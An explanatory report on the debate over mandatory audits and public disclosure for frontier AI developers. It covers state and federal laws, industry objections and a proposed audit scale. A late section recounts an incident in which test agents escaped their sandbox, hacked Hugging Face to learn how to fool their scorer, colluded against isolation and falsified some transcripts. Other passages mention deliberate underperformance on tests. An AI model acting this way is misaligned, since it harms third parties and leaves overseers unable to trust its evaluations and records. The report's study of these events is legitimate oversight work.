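# Arguments against outside review and public disclosure of frontier AI systems, and how well they hold up

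## What outside review and disclosure of frontier AI involve

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power, revenue or both. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses capability instead, counting a system as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

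Since 2024, legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed ways to let people outside frontier AI companies see what the models can do and how the companies manage the dangers. Developers, their investors and their trade associations opposed many of the proposals. Both sides tend to use "oversight", "transparency" and "audit" interchangeably, which blurs the difference between outside review and public disclosure. Outside review is any examination of a developer's systems or practices by people it does not employ. Public disclosure means publishing information for anyone to read. Review can happen with little disclosure, as when an auditor reads nearly everything but publishes very little. Companies can also publish long safety documents that no outsider has checked.

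### Four kinds of scrutiny

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it will help someone break into a computer network. The developer gives the testers a working model, or a connection to one, and they study its responses without needing access to the company's files. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models this way before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies found safety problems that the developers dealt with before launch. The testers and the developer see the results, and everyone else learns only what one of them decides to publish, often in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's behavior and risks.

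In an audit, an independent party checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard, so it examines the company as well as its models. The clearest example is the Illinois law, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on site, take no notes or copies away, and keep the contents confidential. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the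 redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who therefore usually see less than the auditor does.

Audits can apply different standards. Illinois requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lists the topics that the framework must cover but leaves the danger thresholds to the developer, so a company could set lax thresholds, keep to them and pass its audit. A pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further for the very largest developers by having licensed verifiers judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a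 model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging adequacy is far harder than checking whether a company did what it had promised, so an argument against adequacy judgments does not necessarily apply to compliance audits.

In confidential reporting, a developer sends information to an authority, which keeps it from general view. This requires no auditor or access to a model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. One example is a loss of control over a model that causes injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The report can consist of the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened.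 Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a freedom-of-information request. State officials may, however, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2029, the agency must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly account with anonymized, aggregated information.

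Anyone can read a public disclosure, including competitors and attackers. When an Illinois developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it. California's statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, has the same provision in almost the same words.

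These differences matter because people often use an objection to one kind of scrutiny against another. The fear that rivals will learn a company's methods is a natural objection to publishing them. But to use it against an auditor who reads documents in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, a critic needs a further premise, such as that auditors leak. Doubts about the reliability of tests for dangerous capabilities are relevant to mandatory evaluation, but have little to do with whether a company can tell a state agency about an accident within three days. Some objections do apply more widely. All four kinds of scrutiny take money and staff time, so a critic can fairly object to their combined burden. A worry about publicity can also be a reason for audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough because many relevant details are legitimately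 confidential and need expert interpretation.

### Degrees of access

How much outside reviewers can learn depends on their access. With the least access, they use the public product and read what the company has published. Most third-party assessment today goes no further, according to Brundage and colleagues. Reviewers can do this work cheaply and without permission, but they seldom learn the exact conditions under which the company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They also cannot examine a model that the company uses only internally.

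Deeper access to the model might mean testing an early version before release, or one with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get. Testers can then look for abilities that the finished product's safeguards would hide. But they learn little about how the company makes decisions unless they also get governance records, information on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. Interviews could show, for example, whether managers pressed a safety team to approve a launch early.

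Outside review can also cover the model's internals and training process. The internals include the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's consent, so access to them raises security questions that an interview does not. A reviewer can have extensive access of one kind and none of another. For example, a reviewer could read years of governance records without seeing the weights, and an auditor who checks compliance with a written framework may not need them.

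Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2 they see more non-public material, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at the organization as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
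- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The scale is a proposal that none of the laws listed below adopts. It still helps explain the debate, since a critic who says auditing is impossible today and a supporter who says it already happens may mean different levels.

For now, developers mostly grant access through private contracts negotiated with each outside group. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to let auditors see more material without releasing it, such as showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

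### The measures in dispute

The arguments were mostly aimed at the following laws and bills. Each date is when the measure was signed, vetoed, published or introduced, or, for the EU act, when it entered into force. Statuses are as of December 2026.

- August 2024, EU AI Act. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties have applied since August 2025.
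- September 2024, California AB 2013. This is a disclosure law: developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data, a duty that began by January 1, 2026, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. It is in force, though the developer xAI has challenged it in court.
- September 2024, California SB 1047. The bill would have required safety testing and a yearly third-party audit as part of what the California Legislature's later analysis calls a framework to prevent catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
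- July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it is in use. It calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.
- September 2025, California SB 53. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the California Governor's Office (2025) describes a channel for reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law is in force and requires no audit.
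- December 2025, New York's RAISE Act. After amendments in 2026 it follows the same template as SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, with disclosure and incident reports but no audit. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- July 2026, Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It combines disclosure and confidential reporting with an annual audit that has "no analog in California or New York law", in the words of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor has signed it; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit duty a year later.
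- July 2026, the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists disclosure, incident reports, annual audits for large developers and licensed verifiers for very large ones, along with a clause that would bar states from adding duties of their own in these areas. It remains a bill.
- September 2026, California SB 813. A state agency must set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit. The governor has signed it.
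- September 2026, California AB 1405. This law regulates the auditors: the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) provides for a state registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting covered AI audits from then on. The governor has signed it too.

The future of the FRONTIER Act is particularly uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

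California does not require third-party AI assessments, though the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* could suggest otherwise by presenting SB 813 as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for them. Among the American measures that have become law, only the Illinois act requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, and no audit under it is due before 2028. Claims by either side about what mandatory audits of frontier developers will cost or achieve are for now predictions based on voluntary reviews and on other industries.

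Most of these claims are also rhetorical, meaning that people made them to persuade legislators, judges, investors or voters. The term is not a criticism here, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether the person or company making it has money at stake.

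## The case against mandatory review, as its makers put it

Much of the written opposition to outside review dates from the summer of 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, the bill's yearly audits would have begun in 2026. Developers would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was in commercial or public use, plus five years, and show it to the state attorney general on request.

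The audit was one of many duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Developers would also have had to write safety protocols, make sure they could shut a model down completely, and certify its risks under penalty of perjury. Opponents attacked the bill as a whole, and OpenAI never mentioned auditors, so a letter against the bill is not necessarily an argument against audits. A letter also shows only what its signatory held at the time, and several developers have since changed position.

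### Objections to SB 1047

The most direct objections to auditing came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), which manages holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter of August 2 to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, the firm argued that an audit might look simple to a large, established company but would heavily burden a start-up. It added that auditors would struggle because AI safety had no standard metrics or benchmarks. The firm also complained that the bill did nothing to protect confidential material in the reports, so a competitor or a criminal could get it through a public-records request. The version of the bill that LegiPlex summarizes contains an exemption from California's Public Records Act, which would address at least part of that complaint.

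The firm separately argued against the certification duty, predicting that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk to avoid prosecution, until the documents were of little use. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. If the same holds for AI, a disclosure law that produces longer documents could leave the public less informed.

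Meta, which at the time let anyone download its leading models, focused on standards. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June 2024 letter from Meta vice president Rob Sherman, who accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman also thought the bill made unrealistic demands of open-source providers. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

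OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to the choice of legislature. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener on August 21 that the company shared the goal of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. He argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. If states competed for the few people who understand these risks, he said, national policy would be weaker and more fragmented. Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and pointed to leading laboratories' voluntary commitments to the White House.

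Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state board that would oversee them, but his complaint was that California would be in charge. Kwon also noted that OpenAI had endorsed a federal bill to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His letter is good evidence that OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier models, but it only weakly suggests that the company opposed outside review.

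Trade associations also made the federal argument. In May 2024, a coalition wrote to state senators that the federal government was already addressing AI safety appropriately; the letter is on the website of SIIA (2024), a software trade association. Others doubted that there was much danger. NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, joined a letter that called the bill's mass-casualty harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". In September, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the governor to veto the bill, describing the threats as in no way imminent. The request is on the website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024).

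The coalition raised a harder question in its August letter, also published by CCIA (2024). The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, and the coalition asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer cannot rule out that a third party will one day misuse it. This is a serious problem for a law that makes developers liable for insufficient precautions, but much less of one for a compliance audit.

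Some critics would have accepted the bill with changes. Anthropic objected to what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state act against a developer over its precautions before any harm had occurred. The Nation (2024) described the company's position as "support if amended" and reported that Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to create safety plans instead. According to the same article, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill, while Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

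Some forms of outside scrutiny drew little objection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) observed that Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections.

Opposition also came from outside the industry. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised concerns in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited her letter.

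### How the audit clauses fared

California's next attempt, SB 53, had no audit requirement until July 2025, when Wiener agreed to add one in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols and whether those protocols were clear enough to support any conclusion about safety. Each developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a summary.

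The committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but they also took the opposing argument seriously. In comments on a draft report by the governor's expert working group, stakeholders had said that the field of evaluators was immature, standards were lacking and access to models was difficult to get. The committee responded by delaying the start until 2030, which would give the auditing market four years to grow. The staff thought government should encourage markets that serve the public good.

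Despite the delay, the Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2025), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, told the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 21 that relying on third-party audits was premature. The duty was more than four years away, but the BSA may have feared that legislators would commit to audits before anyone knew whether workable standards would exist by 2030.

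About two weeks later the audit clause was gone. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the audit change first. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Risk assessments of internally used models would no longer be public. The bill also no longer protected contractors, including outside auditors and testers, as whistleblowers. Finally, it excused false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith. This bears on a16z's worry about padded disclosures, because it gives lawyers less reason to list every imaginable risk.

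The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade association TechNet wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They considered quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments unnecessary, although the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule. They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would get these confidential summaries from the state, so their security objection was not limited to publication. Rather than make companies justify each redaction, the groups wanted the law to stop asking for sensitive information. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, though $1 million was the maximum and the amount depended on the severity of the violation.

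Sources differ on whether New York's RAISE Act required independent audits. In July 2025 the California committee's staff wrote that it did, citing a version of the bill labeled amendment A. CCIA stated that neither the New York bill nor SB 53 required third-party audits, and objected that some people had lobbied to include them. New York's legislators most likely dropped the requirement after amendment A, since the enacted law has none. CCIA added that even the EU does not require such audits, which is correct if only legal duties count and not the voluntary code.

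By 2026 opponents were also disputing who should certify the auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that various technology trade associations opposed SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organizations, although using one is voluntary. BSA worried that a state designation would give verifiers credibility with customers and courts that they might not deserve, and it urged California to build on established national and international accreditation. BSA had earlier called audits premature. It now described the kind of accreditation it would accept, but did not say when that accreditation would be developed enough to justify a mandate.

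### The case in numbered premises

No single opponent needs to hold every claim in these documents, but the claims fit together into one argument:

1. Outside review is costly and slow, and small developers are least able to bear it.
2. Review exposes trade secrets, because auditors and officials come to hold documents that rivals would like to see.
3. Review creates security risks, because the same documents could help attackers.
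4. No reliable standard exists against which to review a model or a company.
5. Existing measures are enough, or another authority is better placed to act.
6. A legislature should not mandate something whose costs and dangers outweigh what it adds.

Conclusion: the legislature should not mandate outside review of frontier AI.

The sixth premise connects the others to the conclusion. It usually goes unstated, though a16z came close to stating it in a letter saying that the bill's benefits did not match its costs. The letter contains all of the premises in some form. OpenAI relied almost entirely on the fifth, which it supported with a prediction that innovation would slow.

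Cost alone is rarely a sufficient argument against mandatory review. Financial audits are expensive and take up managers' time, but legislatures require them because they think the results are worth having. An opponent who argues from cost therefore also has to show that reviewing AI would achieve little, either because standards are missing or because existing measures are enough. The exception would be a cost high enough to stop companies from developing models at all.

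The secrecy argument needs the same support if losing trade secrets is just one more cost of review. It would be enough on its own if companies had a legal right to their secrets that no public benefit could override. The security argument can also be enough on its own. If giving documents to auditors raised the risk of catastrophe by more than the audits lowered it, review would defeat its own purpose, and people could reject it without weighing lives against money.

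The claim that no reliable standard exists would, if true, be almost enough on its own to justify opposing mandatory review. If reviewers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, their work has no value, and even a small burden is a reason not to require it. But standards can develop, so the claim is a better argument for postponing review than for refusing it permanently. It is also a weaker objection to compliance audits than to reviews that judge whether safety measures are adequate.

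The fifth premise combines the claim that existing measures already reduce the danger enough with the claim that a state should not be the one to act. The first would make a new mandate redundant whoever passes it. The second, on its own, would defeat a state bill even if review were cheap, safe and reliable, but it would not apply to the same bill in Congress.

The claim that standards are missing partly conflicts with the claim that existing measures are enough. If nobody can measure whether a model is safe, nobody can show that voluntary precautions have made it safe. An opponent can avoid this conflict by arguing that the dangers were small to begin with, as NetChoice did, or by proposing to wait for a better authority to write the standards, which was TechNet's position according to The Nation.

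Most of the premises count against review independently, so refuting one does not refute the others. Proof that auditors keep secrets, for example, would not address concerns about cost. But many of the objections support something weaker than rejecting mandatory review. A legislature could respond by exempting small companies, starting later or leaving the matter to Congress. The July version of SB 53 took the first two steps, with a revenue threshold and a 2030 start, but the audit clause was still removed.

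### Different opponents, different reasons

Start-up investors such as a16z care most about fixed costs. The firm argued that large companies have legal departments, whereas start-ups must pay outside counsel and already spend most of their money on computing. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation and predicted that big companies would shape its definitions to their own advantage. He wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications and malicious users instead. None of these arguments supports exempting the largest developers. A law limited to companies with revenue above $500 million avoids much of the objection, although a16z also feared that regulators would widen the scope over time.

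Open-weight developers release their models' weights for anyone to download and modify, and they cannot recall the copies or supervise how people use them. Duties that continue after release, such as shutdown or liability for altered versions, are therefore far harder for them than for a company that runs its models on its own servers. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, argued that burdens on open-source work would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary ones. Mozilla (2024), writing with the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, accepted that safety is a shared responsibility but asked lawmakers to divide it in a tailored and proportionate way.

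Secrecy matters less to developers that have already published their models' weights, at least where the weights are concerned. They can present openness as a form of outside review. In its letter, a16z pointed out that governments and the public can evaluate open models more transparently than closed ones. But published weights don't show how a company decides whether a model is safe to release.

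A closed laboratory keeps its weights and methods secret, so it has more to lose from a leak and more reason to care who receives its documents. It can also afford lawyers, which makes a single national rule attractive, even a demanding one. In their 2024 letters, OpenAI asked for federal rules and Anthropic asked for a different kind of enforcement. Neither relied on the start-up investor's complaint that companies could not afford to comply.

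These interests sometimes conflict. In 2024 a16z attacked SB 1047 for reaching start-ups. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet criticized SB 53 for leaving out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model. No single threshold could satisfy both complaints. The second also rests on the premise that powerful models can be dangerous, and the coalition wrote of "very real risks" from small but malicious models. A year earlier, a coalition led by the same chamber had dismissed the threats as not imminent. Opinion may have changed with the technology, but anyone who combines the two coalition letters into one case has to choose between their premises.

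### Why interested parties deserve a hearing

The best reason to take these arguments seriously, even from companies with money at stake, is that the companies know the burdens and risks first-hand. A developer can say how many engineers would have to leave other work to prepare for an audit, which documents would help a rival, and where a stolen file would do the most damage. Outsiders mostly have to guess. An investor with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies is also well placed to see what young firms spend on lawyers. Legislators who ignored this knowledge could easily write a duty that is more burdensome than they intended or that requires collecting information nobody can keep safe.

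That authority does not extend to every premise. A developer is an expert on its own expenses and secrets, but has no comparable advantage in predicting whether Congress will act. It may well know more than anyone else about the dangers of its models, which is one of the main reasons others want to examine them. Claims about cost are also difficult for outsiders to check while companies keep the figures private. The 14-page a16z letter includes no estimate of what an audit would cost. Developers that have gone through voluntary reviews could supply one from their own records.

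## The case for mandatory review, and developers' conditional support for it

The case for mandatory review starts from the fact that a developer knows its own models better than anyone else does. Customers, insurers and legislators have to decide how far to trust a model, but most of what they know about its safety comes from the company that sells it. That company benefits from favorable claims, and outsiders can't check them properly without seeing its unpublished material.

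Brundage and colleagues make this case at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, an independent party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing the public version of a chatbot is therefore not an audit, however skilled the testers are.

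The paper gives two reasons why a company's own review is not enough. First, the company may fail to foresee the harm its systems could do outside the company, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, it has to judge whether a model is safe while racing competitors to release it. A second opinion would help with honest mistakes, but only a reviewer who doesn't profit from the launch can correct for the pressure to release.

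Brundage and colleagues expect published information to become less useful over time. Companies may publish less about their safeguards, because criminals could use the details to get around them. As systems grow more complex, their outputs will reveal less about how they work, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. Opponents raise the same security objection about criminals, but supporters use it as a reason to show the details to auditors instead of the public.

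To show that audits should be compulsory, supporters rely on a further argument about competition. Careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety. If audits are voluntary, the careful companies pay for them and the careless ones, which most need checking, stay away. Brundage and colleagues conclude that participation should be wide, but they recommend achieving this through government purchasing rules and clearer insurance coverage rather than a general legal duty. They also describe how companies pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, for certification when buyers avoid untested goods. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to argue that pressure from buyers and insurers will not persuade the remaining companies to take part, or not soon enough. There is some historical support for this, since the United States made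 drug approval before sale compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Supporters of mandatory review also have interests at stake. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organizations would gain influence, and in some cases business, under a mandate.

### What auditors would do at each level

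Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found it weak in most respects. Developers often did not disclose how the tests were done, and sometimes did not name the testers. Most assessments covered a single point in time, although companies kept changing their products afterward. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access, which was limited for most of them, and sometimes for money. They also spent most of their effort on models and little on the companies' safety culture or decision-making.

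This last gap can make a correct finding misleading. An auditor might show that a company's flagship product is well controlled, but the company may be running a riskier version internally, or may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still do harm when connected to other software and given a long task. And if thieves can copy the weights, the safeguards on the public product hardly matter. For these reasons the paper recommends auditing the whole company, with audits that become more thorough at each of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

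An AAL-1 audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model without seeing its internals, and can turn its safety filters on and off. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities and interview a few key employees, but rely on the company's written statements for much of their other information. According to the paper, one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

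An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. The auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, and records of how the company uses its computing power. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and check statistically that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also compare written policy with what employees say happens. In January 2026 the paper estimated that such audits would be possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and agreed on methods.

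At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to the models' internals and the authority to examine anything that causes concern. AAL-4 adds continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade", meaning that rival governments could rely on it.

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud. This weakens the case for a mandate today, because much of that case rests on the developer's incentive to mislead, and audits that could rule out deliberate deception are not yet feasible. Today's audits could still catch errors and wishful thinking, and they might deter some dishonesty, since lying to an auditor in writing is riskier than leaving something out of a system card.

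### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

After an incident in July 2026, a developer's account of its own failure could be compared with one by outsiders. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a 91-page report.

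OpenAI's report was fairly candid. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A company can evidently publish embarrassing facts about itself without an auditor forcing it to.

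The outside investigators added a much more detailed account of what the agents did during the week of the attack, and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

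The most important addition is Wijk and colleagues' conclusion that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer can deal with stolen answers by guarding them better. Agents that work together to corrupt the scoring are a more serious problem, because developers use such tests to judge whether a model is safe.

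The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, which are the records people would use to reconstruct what the agents had done. However, in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the falsifications were easy to notice and that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Readers could check some of this because the outside report quoted the agents' reasoning. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report contained almost none of that reasoning.

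However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so comparing the two documents cannot show what OpenAI would have found or published on its own.

The episode also shows how much a developer controls when review is voluntary. OpenAI chose the dates and questions that the investigators could examine. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed them to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators stated that they had disclosed every removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

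OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice to fill gaps, for six days in all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that it took the team until the last day to understand the complex way the agents had organized themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have a poorer account. The extra visits reflect well on the company, but the investigators had no right to them.

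The investigation's scope excluded several large questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised the company's own systems, and whether its planned repairs would work. On these questions, the public has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the same reporters that the investigation covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use its lessons to support future investigations better.

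Besides limited access, the three investigators faced transcripts too long for them to read, so they had AI models analyze them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. A legal right to more documents would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

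The best evidence for a mandate is in a footnote to the outside report, where Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. So even reviewers who refuse fees have to think about their next invitation, and a legal right of access would give them less reason to worry about it.

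That right would have to cover incidents. A yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois, would probably not have produced anything like this report. METR has proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data.

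Despite the incident, outsiders can learn a lot from voluntary review when developers cooperate. Two months earlier, in May 2026, METR published a study of AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for the study, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Supporters of a mandate worry about the developer that refuses, or that stops cooperating when the findings start to cost it money.

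### How developers moved in 2026

Anthropic had begun to ask for mandatory review before the incident. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His stated reason was that AI advances quickly while legislation moves very slowly.

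At the same time, Anthropic published a detailed framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, the authorities could block risky models, and Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

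OpenAI released its own governance blueprint that month, which included severe-risk evaluations and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence, although they read like a list, and that the most important ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out.

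In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. He argued that rapid progress required a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the essay led to talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks were still going on in mid-September.

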